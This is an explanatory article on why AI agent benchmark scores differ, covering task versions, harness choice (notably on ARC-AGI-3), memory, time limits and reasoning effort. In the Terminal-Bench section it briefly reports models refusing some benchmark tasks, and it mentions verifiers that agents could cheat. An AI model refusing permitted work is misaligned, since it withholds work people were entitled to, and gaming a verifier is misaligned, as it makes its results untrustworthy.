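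In tool benchmarks, the agent calls services directly instead of working through a screen. In tau-bench, from the software company Sierra, the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. It must follow a written policy and has tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders. The verifier compares the final state of the database with the state the correct actions would have produced. A second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can affect the score considerably. The later tau²-bench adds telephone support, in which the simulated customer also has to operate a device.

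MCP Atlas, from Scale AI, tests whether an agent can find and combine tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A judging model checks the agent's answer against a list of facts. Toolathlon, from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), has 108 tasks across everyday and professional applications, and scripts check what the agent did. The benchmarks' creators also run some of the tests whose results developers quote. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) takes its MCP Atlas results from Scale's leaderboard and its Toolathlon results for Gemini from the HKUST researchers.

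AutomationBench tests whether agents can complete automated workflows. It comes from Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications. Scores on AutomationBench are much lower than on Toolathlon. Fable 5 scored 17.4% on AutomationBench, according to the Anthropic system card. Agentpedia, a website about coding agents, lists the same model at 61.7% on Toolathlon, with about 20 turns per task.

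### The best scores by benchmark

The table below gives the best score for each benchmark in the system card, announcements and leaderboards named in its last column. Most of these scores predate the models in two November announcements, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so newer models may have exceeded some of them. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on Terminal-Bench-Science after the GPT-6.2 release.

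| Benchmark | Tasks behind the score | Best score | Model and release date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 Python issues | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 issues in nine languages | 92.2% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public issues | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 coding tasks | 74.1% (Meta has reported 75.4%) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; Vellum for Meta's figure |
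| Real-SWE | 10 tasks in private code | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Specific Labs |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 terminal tasks | 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research workflows | 68.1% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| ProgramBench | 166 programs to rebuild | 84–93% of tests | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic |
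| OSWorld-Verified | 361 desktop tasks | 85.4% | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long desktop workflows | 44.3% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| Toolathlon | 108 tool tasks | 61.7% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Agentpedia |
| AutomationBench | Business automations | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI |

### Why scores on different benchmarks do not convert

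Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 92.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 54.9% on SWE-bench Multimodal. Anthropic averaged each score over five runs of the same model in its standard configuration, so the differences don't come from using a stronger or weaker model.

Subtracting a fixed number of points from a Verified score doesn't reliably estimate a Pro score, because the gap varies by model. In the same system card, the gap is 15.2 points for Mythos 5, 19.4 for Opus 4.8 (88.6% on Verified and 69.2% on Pro), and 26.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.6% and 54.2%). The three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Because both benchmarks use the same kind of task, a curve fitted to enough models could give a rough Pro estimate from a Verified score.

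Such a curve would be of little use between benchmarks that have less in common. In OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 both score about 74% on DeepSWE, 0.1 points apart. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same table gives Gemini 19.1% and Opus 5 52.6%, a 33-point gap that their DeepSWE scores would not have predicted. Part of that gap may come from the harness, since on the public leaderboard Gemini runs in mini-SWE-agent and Opus in Claude Code.

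This can happen even with identical harnesses. Suppose benchmark A has 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, while benchmark B has 50 of each. A model that solves every easy task and no hard ones scores 90% on A and 50% on B. A second model carelessly fails 10 of the easy tasks on A but solves all the hard ones. It also scores 90% on A, but with the same success rates it would score about 94% on B. The score on B depends on how well a model does on each kind of task, which its overall score on A doesn't show.

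### Subsets and editions under one name

Developers do not always run every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its infrastructure. The limit on how much this could matter follows in the same way as for the 16 tasks that Epoch AI itself leaves out. If a model has score s on m of a benchmark's n tasks, its score on all n must satisfy

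sm/n ≤ full score ≤ sm/n + (n − m)/n

A model that solved 334 of the 477 tasks, or 70.0%, would score 66.8% on the full 500 if it failed every missing task (the lower limit) and 71.4% if it solved them all (the upper limit).

The width of the range equals the share of the benchmark left out, which is 4.6 points for those 23 tasks. The range is wider for ProgramBench because Anthropic excludes 34 of the 200 programs, on which the original program itself passed fewer than 90% of the hidden tests. Excluding them is sensible, since a perfect copy would fail those tests too, but an average over the remaining 166 could differ by up to 17 points from an average over all 200.

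The same calculation is almost useless for SWE-bench Pro, because Mythos 5's 80.3% corresponds to about 587 of the 731 public tasks, and its score on all 1,865 could in principle be anywhere from 31.5% to 92.3%. The private tasks need a separate test. Two developers who both ran the public set can still compare their results if other conditions match, but neither result measures how the model handles unpublished commercial code.

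Named subsets can be much easier or harder than the whole benchmark. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, has 150 tasks that also assess code quality. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the Diamond subset and 46.3% on the Main subset. OpenAI used version 1.1 and reports 53.5% for the same model on Main and 64.9% on an Extended set. All four scores could be labeled "FrontierCode". The two developers' effort settings may also differ, since OpenAI reports the highest score at any setting, but Anthropic's Diamond and Main scores come from the same setting.

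Corrections to a benchmark can change a score as much as a new model does. *Provider: Google*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists results for the original and cleaned versions of tau-bench's airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the cleaned ones. The later Gemini 3.0 Pro scores 58.8% on the original tasks, six points higher than 2.5 Pro. A reader who overlooked the version labels and compared 71.8% with 58.8% would mistake this improvement for a 13-point decline.

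Published OSWorld 2.0 results differ in both the tasks they cover and how they are scored. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at 44.33%, counting only completed workflows. OpenAI reports 70.2% for Opus 5 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but these are partial scores, which credit an agent for the parts of a workflow it completed, and they cover only the tasks that work without internet access. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 26-point difference for Opus 5 comes from partial credit and how much from the choice of tasks. OpenAI also says its Claude figures do not use the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, so at least three sets of OSWorld 2.0 results are in circulation.

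Benchmarks with similar names may not share tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a selection from SWE-bench, but ProgramBench Vetted is a new set of 50 tasks that Vetto built on the same idea as Meta's 200 ProgramBench tasks. Another benchmark on Snorkel AI's site, SWE-bench CLI, tests changes across several files, and the best model there, Opus 5.5, scores 16.6%. A reader who mistook that for a score on the original SWE-bench would think models had become much worse.

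### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.0

Terminal-Bench has changed more often than any of the others. Version 1.0 appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks. Version 2.0 followed in November with 89 harder ones, and version 2.1 repaired 28 of these in May 2026 without changing the total. In July 2026, version 3.0 replaced the whole set with 74 tasks previously called Frontier-Bench. A month later, version 4.0 removed eight of those tasks and added none.

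Fable 5 has scores on three of these versions. It scored 84.3% on version 2.1 in Anthropic's system card, and Snorkel AI lists it at 34.1% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. The harness also changed, from mini-SWE-agent for version 2.1 to Claude Code for version 4.0, but most of the 50-point fall between versions 2.1 and 3.0 presumably reflects the harder tasks. Old versions stay in use after new ones come out. In September, when version 4.0 was already out, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 85.02% for that model on version 2.1, with older Claude models taking over some tasks that it refused. Fable 5.1 has 57.9% on version 4.0.

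Up to version 3.0, a new first number meant roughly what it means in a film title: a sequel. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave each part of the number a fixed meaning. In a version x.y.z, the part that increases tells an evaluator what to do with existing results:

| Number that increases | What has changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| x | The agent's side of the test: tasks, instructions, data, tools, time or memory | Rerun the agent |
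| y | The verifier, for example a test that was too strict or that an agent could cheat | Regrade the saved attempts |
| z | Documentation and other details that affect neither the attempt nor its grade | Reuse the score |

An agent given a clearer instruction or more memory may act differently from the first step, so its old attempts are no longer evidence of what it would do, and it has to be rerun. A corrected verifier changes only how finished work is judged, so that work can be regraded. Regrading takes much less computation, but it requires the evaluator to have saved what the agent produced, not just the final percentage. The rule does not apply to earlier releases, so regrading may not have been enough for the change from 2.0 to 2.1.

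By this rule, the release after 3.0 had to be 4.0 rather than 3.1, because the maintainers changed the task set and the agents' resources. They removed two tasks that every recent model solved in all five attempts, two that models refused to do and two whose solutions had become public. The last two had unresolved problems with quality or with running on different platforms. They also fixed 19 tasks by their own count, or 20 by Snorkel AI's.

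The removals alone can move a score in either direction. Take a model that solved 37 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0, or 50.0%, and suppose that its results on the other 66 tasks stay the same. If r is the number of removed tasks that it had solved, its new score is

(37 − r) / 66

If the model had solved all eight removed tasks, it keeps 29 passes and its score falls to 43.9%. If it had solved none, it keeps all 37 and its score rises to 56.1%. The score stays at 50.0% only if r is 4, which means the model solved the removed tasks at the same rate as the rest. Removing the tasks could therefore raise or lower the same model's score by about six points. In practice, a recent model would have solved at least the two tasks that all its competitors solved, which lowers its best possible result to 35 out of 66, or 53.0%.

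Per-task results would show the value of r without a rerun. The maintainers still require a rerun because of the other changes, which seem to have mattered more, judging by the published scores. The next table applies the calculation to three models on Snorkel AI's leaderboards. It counts the two tasks that every recent model solved as passes for each of the three.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Range that the removals alone allow | Version 4.0 |
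|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 35.8–44.8% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 26.7–35.8% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 26.1–35.2% | 44.5% |

All three models scored above the maximum that the removals alone could produce. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it by only 1.5 points, which chance could explain, since the version 4.0 scores have margins of error of three to four points. Both Claude models exceeded it by about nine points, probably because of the repaired tasks and more generous resources. Different settings may also have contributed. For example, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a deeplearning.ai news article, lists Opus 5 at 43.5% on version 3.0 instead of 42.7%.

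The update also changed the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was half a point ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 and 7.2 points behind it on version 4.0. A table that mixed the versions would show Fable 5 ahead by 9.9 points if it used Fable 5's version 4.0 score and GPT-5.6 Sol's version 3.0 score, or behind by 3.2 points if it used the opposite pairing.

Matching the version number removes this problem, but some tables still report different scores. For Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the leaderboard lists 53.9%, OpenAI reports 52.6%, and Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* gives 51.8%. Those differences fall within the leaderboard's margin of 3.2 points. The gap is larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on version 0.1, while Snorkel AI lists the same model at 40.0% without a version number.

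Removing solved tasks will also make it harder for readers to follow progress over time. Each time the maintainers drop a task that every leading model solves, all of those models' scores fall slightly. Dropping only the two saturated tasks would lower the score of the model with 37 passes out of 74 from 50.0% to 48.6%. If the maintainers also keep adding harder tasks, as they plan to, the top score could stay near 60% for years while the models improved a great deal. To measure that improvement, an evaluator would have to run old and new models on the same version.

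## The harness around the model

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same version of a benchmark and get different scores because they chose different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could still use. Neither gave the model extra tools or hints about the games.

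### How each part can turn a failure into a pass

The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a task. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, which also grades code quality, it used the system prompt to tell the model to follow each project's conventions and avoid creating excessive test files. Without that instruction, an agent could fix the bug and still lose marks for adding unnecessary files. OpenAI says the wording resembles part of the Codex prompt and that it did not tune the wording for the benchmark. Even a prompt meant to be neutral can favour some models. ARC Prize rewrote its standard prompt after GPT and Gemini models responded to it differently from the others, according to the testing notes in its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

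Tools determine which actions an agent can take and what feedback it gets when an action fails. Anthropic found in its early work on SWE-bench that models gave wrong file paths after moving to another folder, so it made its editing tool accept only full paths. In the SymPy task from the first section, an agent that has moved into a subfolder might look for the right file using a path that no longer works. It might then conclude that the file doesn't exist and put its fix somewhere else.

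The way an agent edits files also affects its results. If it has to rewrite a whole file to change one line, it can accidentally alter another function and fail a regression test. If it refers to line numbers, an earlier edit may have shifted them. Anthropic had the best results when the model quoted the passage to replace and supplied the new text. Its tool made the change only if the passage occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error so the agent could try again. This check can stop an agent that has worked out the correct fix from putting it in the wrong place.

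Most current models write private reasoning before they act, and a harness can keep that reasoning or discard it after each action. Suppose an agent works out at step 20 why `kernS` crashes. If the harness discards the explanation, the agent has to work it out again at step 21, and may get it wrong.

When a long run fills the context window, the simplest remedy is truncation, which deletes the oldest messages. An agent that no longer has a record of a failed fix may use its remaining steps to try it again. Compaction replaces the old messages with a summary, which may omit why the fix failed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental option to Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

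Some harnesses let an agent start helper agents, each with an empty context window. A helper could search hundreds of SymPy files for uses of `kernS` and report back in two sentences, which leaves the main agent more of its own context window for the fix. But the main agent can fail if the report omits the use that matters.

A harness can let a model retry a malformed reply. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 can name an action in ordinary text or send it in a structured format. If the structured reply is invalid, ARC Prize's harness prompts the model again. A stricter harness might end the game there, so a formatting error would count as a failure to solve the game. Restarting the whole task, unlike retrying one reply, gives the agent a second attempt, so the result no longer measures pass@1.

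Finally, the stopping rule determines when a run ends. Many harnesses end the run after any reply without a tool call. If a model writes that it will run the tests but doesn't call the tool, such a harness submits the untested code. Another harness might prompt the model to continue, and the tests could then reveal an error that the model still has time to correct.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 adapter changes

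The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, created ARC-AGI-3 to test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured squares and must work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the percentage of games finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests.

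ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which lets the model write notes and choose which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds the context-management features from the model developer's own interface. For OpenAI's models, this means two changes, which OpenAI details in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

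First, the adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The standard harness discarded it after each action, leaving only the record of moves and brief notes. Second, the adapter uses compaction, whereas the standard harness used truncation, deleting the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

That limit is tight for these games. The action format allows coordinates from 0 to 63 in each direction, which implies a grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares. At one character per square, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. In one game that ARC Prize describes, GPT-6 Astra was still writing notes at frame 708. By then, the truncation that OpenAI described would have removed most of what the model had seen, except what it had put in its notes.

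OpenAI tested the two changes on its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. The new harness also measured the context limit in tokens instead of characters, but OpenAI says this makes little difference because the grids use about one token per character. The games, the available actions and the model's weights stayed the same, so this is good evidence that memory handling caused most of the improvement. But OpenAI tested the two changes together, and its published scores don't show how much each contributed.

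### The double scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games, which it does not publish but has to send to the developer's servers during a test. It used both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
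| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from different effort settings. Each is the best result for its harness. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points.

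Reasoning effort affects the score a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where all six scores fall within 3.2 points. This is probably because the standard harness drops the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has to analyse the game again before every action, and more thinking helps it do so. The adapter keeps the reasoning, so the analysis accumulates. Oddly, the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, perhaps because it wrote more of its analysis in the visible notes, which the harness kept. But ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

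The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses.

OpenAI advertised the higher score. The results table in its launch announcement listed GPT-6 Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had run Astra in its own harness with two changed settings, which did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%. The draft figure matches the adapter score at maximum effort, and the published figure matches the adapter score at high effort, which was the best of the six.

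TNW points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%. The gap between the advertised scores is 92.1 points, which can be divided in two ways. In the standard harness, Astra led Sol by 54.9 points, which leaves 37.2 for the change of harness and effort. The other way is to compare both models in the adapter, where OpenAI estimated on launch day that Sol would score about 30%. On that estimate, the models differ by about 70 points and the harness accounts for only about 22. The results differ because the adapter helped Astra more than Sol, so no single figure for its effect applies to both models.

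Either way, Astra was a large improvement. OpenAI could have printed 62.7% beside 7.8% and still shown a score eight times as high. Even those two results may not be fully comparable. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in the table cost more. If Sol ran under the limit, Astra also had a larger budget.

ARC Prize's policy is to report results from the two harnesses separately and label each one. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains both labels. However, the overview table in its *Results* has no harness column and gives one figure per model: 99.95% for GPT-6, 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. This is the same mixture of harnesses as in OpenAI's announcement.

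That table lists GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, at 100.00%. The model scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That is 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the same harness. The new model gained almost nothing in the adapter because GPT-6 Astra had already scored nearly 100% there.

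### How much the harness matters on other benchmarks

Differences on software benchmarks are usually smaller. In late 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing the harness altered SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A typical change of harness would matter less, but differences of this size are large enough to reorder a leaderboard where the best few models are only a point or two apart.

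A study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An 8-point gap is four tasks, which could arise if, for example, two harnesses gave different outcomes on ten tasks, with one solving seven of them and the other three. If each of those ten outcomes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that any of its harnesses solves more tasks than another. It is much stronger evidence that they differ in token use, since chance is unlikely to produce a fortyfold difference.

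Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes a case where the harness mattered far more. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. These are the percentages of its 45 tasks that two Claude models solved in a harness built for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, and in Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
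|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while the older Opus 4.1 scored nine points lower. With CORE-Agent, the newer model appears to be worse than the older one, also by nine points. Each nine-point difference amounts to only four of the 45 tasks and could be chance, but a 36-point gain is hard to explain by chance.

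### Why the differences vary so much

Memory handling matters more in the ARC-AGI-3 games than it seems to in most software tasks, probably partly because of where an agent's progress is stored. When an agent edits SymPy, its changes remain on disk, and it can reread the code or rerun a test if it forgets something. In ARC-AGI-3, the current screen doesn't show what the agent has learned about the rules. That knowledge exists only in the model's context, so a harness that discards the context also discards the progress.

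The scoring rules also differ. On SWE-bench, an agent that takes 300 steps to fix a bug gets the same credit as one that takes 12. ARC-AGI-3 penalises unnecessary actions, so a model that forgets the rules and has to rediscover them loses marks even if it finishes the level. An inefficient harness would therefore lower an ARC-AGI-3 score directly, whereas in the ICML study the inefficiency appeared mostly in the token counts.

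Swapping one coding harness for a similar one may change little, for example when both provide a shell, an editor and the full history. But a harness can also supply part of the solution. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code while it plays. In a maze game with moving guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its baseline had no code interpreter.

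A harness designed around particular tasks can have an even larger effect, but only on those tasks. ARC Prize's technical report describes a harness that designers at Duke University developed for a small set of public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

Finally, a harness can't improve results much if the model already solves nearly every task, or if the tasks are far beyond it. It matters most when the model can do each step but loses track along the way. GPT-6 Astra seems to have had this problem in the standard harness, since it could play almost perfectly once it kept its reasoning.

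### Standard or native harness

ARC Prize says it keeps a standard harness because this allows the same comparison across developers, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use the settings it deploys in its products. Its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes that reasoning tests them under conditions they rarely encounter in use.

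The evidence supports OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the model's difficulty came from the harness, so its 7.8% score understates how well it can learn a simple game. The training experiments described earlier also support this, since models did worse in unfamiliar harnesses. However, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as Sol, so a model can overcome much of this handicap. One way is to take better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded rules, positions and plans in a compact notation of its own, more precisely than other models did.

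A standard harness may also treat models unequally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two models had different amounts of memory despite running on identical harness code, and part of Opus 5's lead over Sol (30.2% to 7.8%) came from the difference in interfaces.

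OpenAI's own comparison had a different problem. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that Sol, at 38.3%, had beaten Opus 5, at 30.2%, but the two scores don't show which model was better. Sol's new score came from the public games, where it had also done better in the standard harness (13.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official result). Opus 5's score was official, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the short testing window allowed a run only at high effort.

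François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. In a response to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue". This is a sensible rule for official results. It excludes a harness like Duke's but allows a model to keep its reasoning, which is an ordinary feature of the product.

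TNW is right that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system. It contrasts that system with the model OpenAI sells, but customers can use both settings too, as TNW says. The stronger reason not to call this a product score is that the adapter isn't Codex or ChatGPT and lacks their tools and most of their instructions. It is closer to a standard harness with the developer's own memory handling, so the score doesn't show how well Codex would play.

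Scores from harnesses that suit each model can also be poor at ranking the models. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. In ARC Prize's overview table, six models released since September score between 96% and 100%, too close together for single runs to separate reliably. Top scores on the standard harness are still below 100%, and the models can rank differently on it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, 8.7 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. In the overview table, Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, presumably from the adapter, and is 2.3 points behind Astra.

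The two models score almost the same on these games with the adapter, which is closer to how a well-built application would use them. The standard scores suggest that Fable 5.2 does better when it has to rely on its own notes. That matters to a developer whose software discards the model's reasoning, though turning on the missing settings would probably help more than switching models.

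## Hardware, time limits, reasoning effort and model access

Two evaluators who agree on the model, the tasks and the harness must still choose how much memory the container gets, how long the agent may work, how much the model thinks before it acts, and whose servers run the model. Any of these choices can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between the best models on a leaderboard.

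### Memory

Container software controls memory through a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for a container, and a hard limit, at which the machine kills the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended an amount of memory and processing power for each task but did not specify how evaluators should enforce those figures.

Anthropic at first used the recommended figure for both settings. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. With no margin between the two settings, even a brief spike in memory use could kill a container. The leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed their allocation for a short time.

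To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap.

The score varied by just under 2 points up to three times the recommended resources. The p-value was 0.40, meaning that if resources had no effect, chance would still produce differences that large about 40% of the time. Most of the agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. Attempts rescued from a crash could explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so more than half of it came from attempts that had not been crashing. With more resources,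 those agents could install large packages, start several processes at once and run test suites that use a lot of memory. The total gain from strict enforcement to no cap was 6 points, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

In one Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, a memory limit can favour one model over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, including pandas and scikit-learn. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. Both approaches work when memory is plentiful, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory while installing the data-science libraries, before the agent has written any of its solution.

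A tight limit therefore rewards agents that use resources sparingly, and a loose one rewards agents that make good use of heavy tools. Results under tight limits are more useful to someone who plans to run agents in small containers, and results under loose limits to someone who wants to know what a model can do at its best. Readers can't tell which of the two the evaluator tested if a score is reported without resource figures.

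Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit for each task. The limit should be far enough above the allocation to prevent accidental crashes, but not so far that the score clearly rises. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended figure. This is a sensible compromise, though the difference of nearly 2 points could be either chance or a real effect. Anthropic also calibrated the limit on its own models. The effect had the same direction in several of them but varied in size, and Anthropic did not rigorously test other developers' models. A model that tends to install heavier software might still reach the limit.

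Memory matters less on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic tested 227 problems with 10 samples each, raising memory to as much as five times the baseline. The score rose with memory, but only by 1.54 percentage points in total. That is about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts, if each memory setting had its own 10 samples per problem.

Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know the evaluators used matching configurations. This threshold suits Terminal-Bench 2.0 better than SWE-bench, where even a fivefold change in memory changed scores by only about 1.5 points. The threshold is too low if one evaluator strictly enforced the recommended resource figures and the other set no cap, because that difference alone could produce a 6-point lead.

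### Time and token limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Leading models rarely or never reach the eight-hour time limit.

A shorter limit would make the score depend partly on how busy the model's servers were. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, once listed GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's servers at 45 tokens per second and 19.2 minutes per task on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and at another time at 39 tokens per second and 22.2 minutes. An agent with a tight deadline would produce about 13% fewer tokens at the slower speed. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not formally measured the effect.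 A developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that runs out of time. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives it zero, so an agent that has already fixed the bug but is still checking its work at the deadline gets no credit. Terminal-Bench 3.0 made this less likely by telling agents how long they had. Knowing the time limit can also change how an agent works long before the deadline, since an agent with hours left can try a slow approach first.

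The verifier can have a time limit too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so that slow but correct code no longer counted as a failure.

Besides limiting time, developers and evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may write in one reply. In Claude Sonnet 5's leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, some attempts ended because a reply was too long or time ran out. The run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The Terminal-Bench maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, which they say might have helped. Sonnet 5's score of 12.4% may therefore understate what it can do, but nobody has published a run with the higher cap to show by how much.

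Token totals in the billions are mostly input. The harness sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step, so the same file contents and error messages can be counted hundreds of times. In the Intelligence Index tests, GPT-6 Astra processed 1.68 billion input tokens and generated 54.3 million output tokens, a ratio of about 31 to 1. A total that includes input can't be compared with a count of output tokens alone.

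### What more thinking buys

Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at all five of its levels of reasoning effort. The Intelligence Index includes agentic work in business software and the terminal, but also tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the results in this table are not purely agentic:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |
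| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |

The first increase in effort, from low to medium, gains by far the most points per added token, with 9 points for 7.9 million more tokens. Going from high to max adds 2 points for 28.7 million more tokens and more than doubles the average time per task. A task costs $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max.

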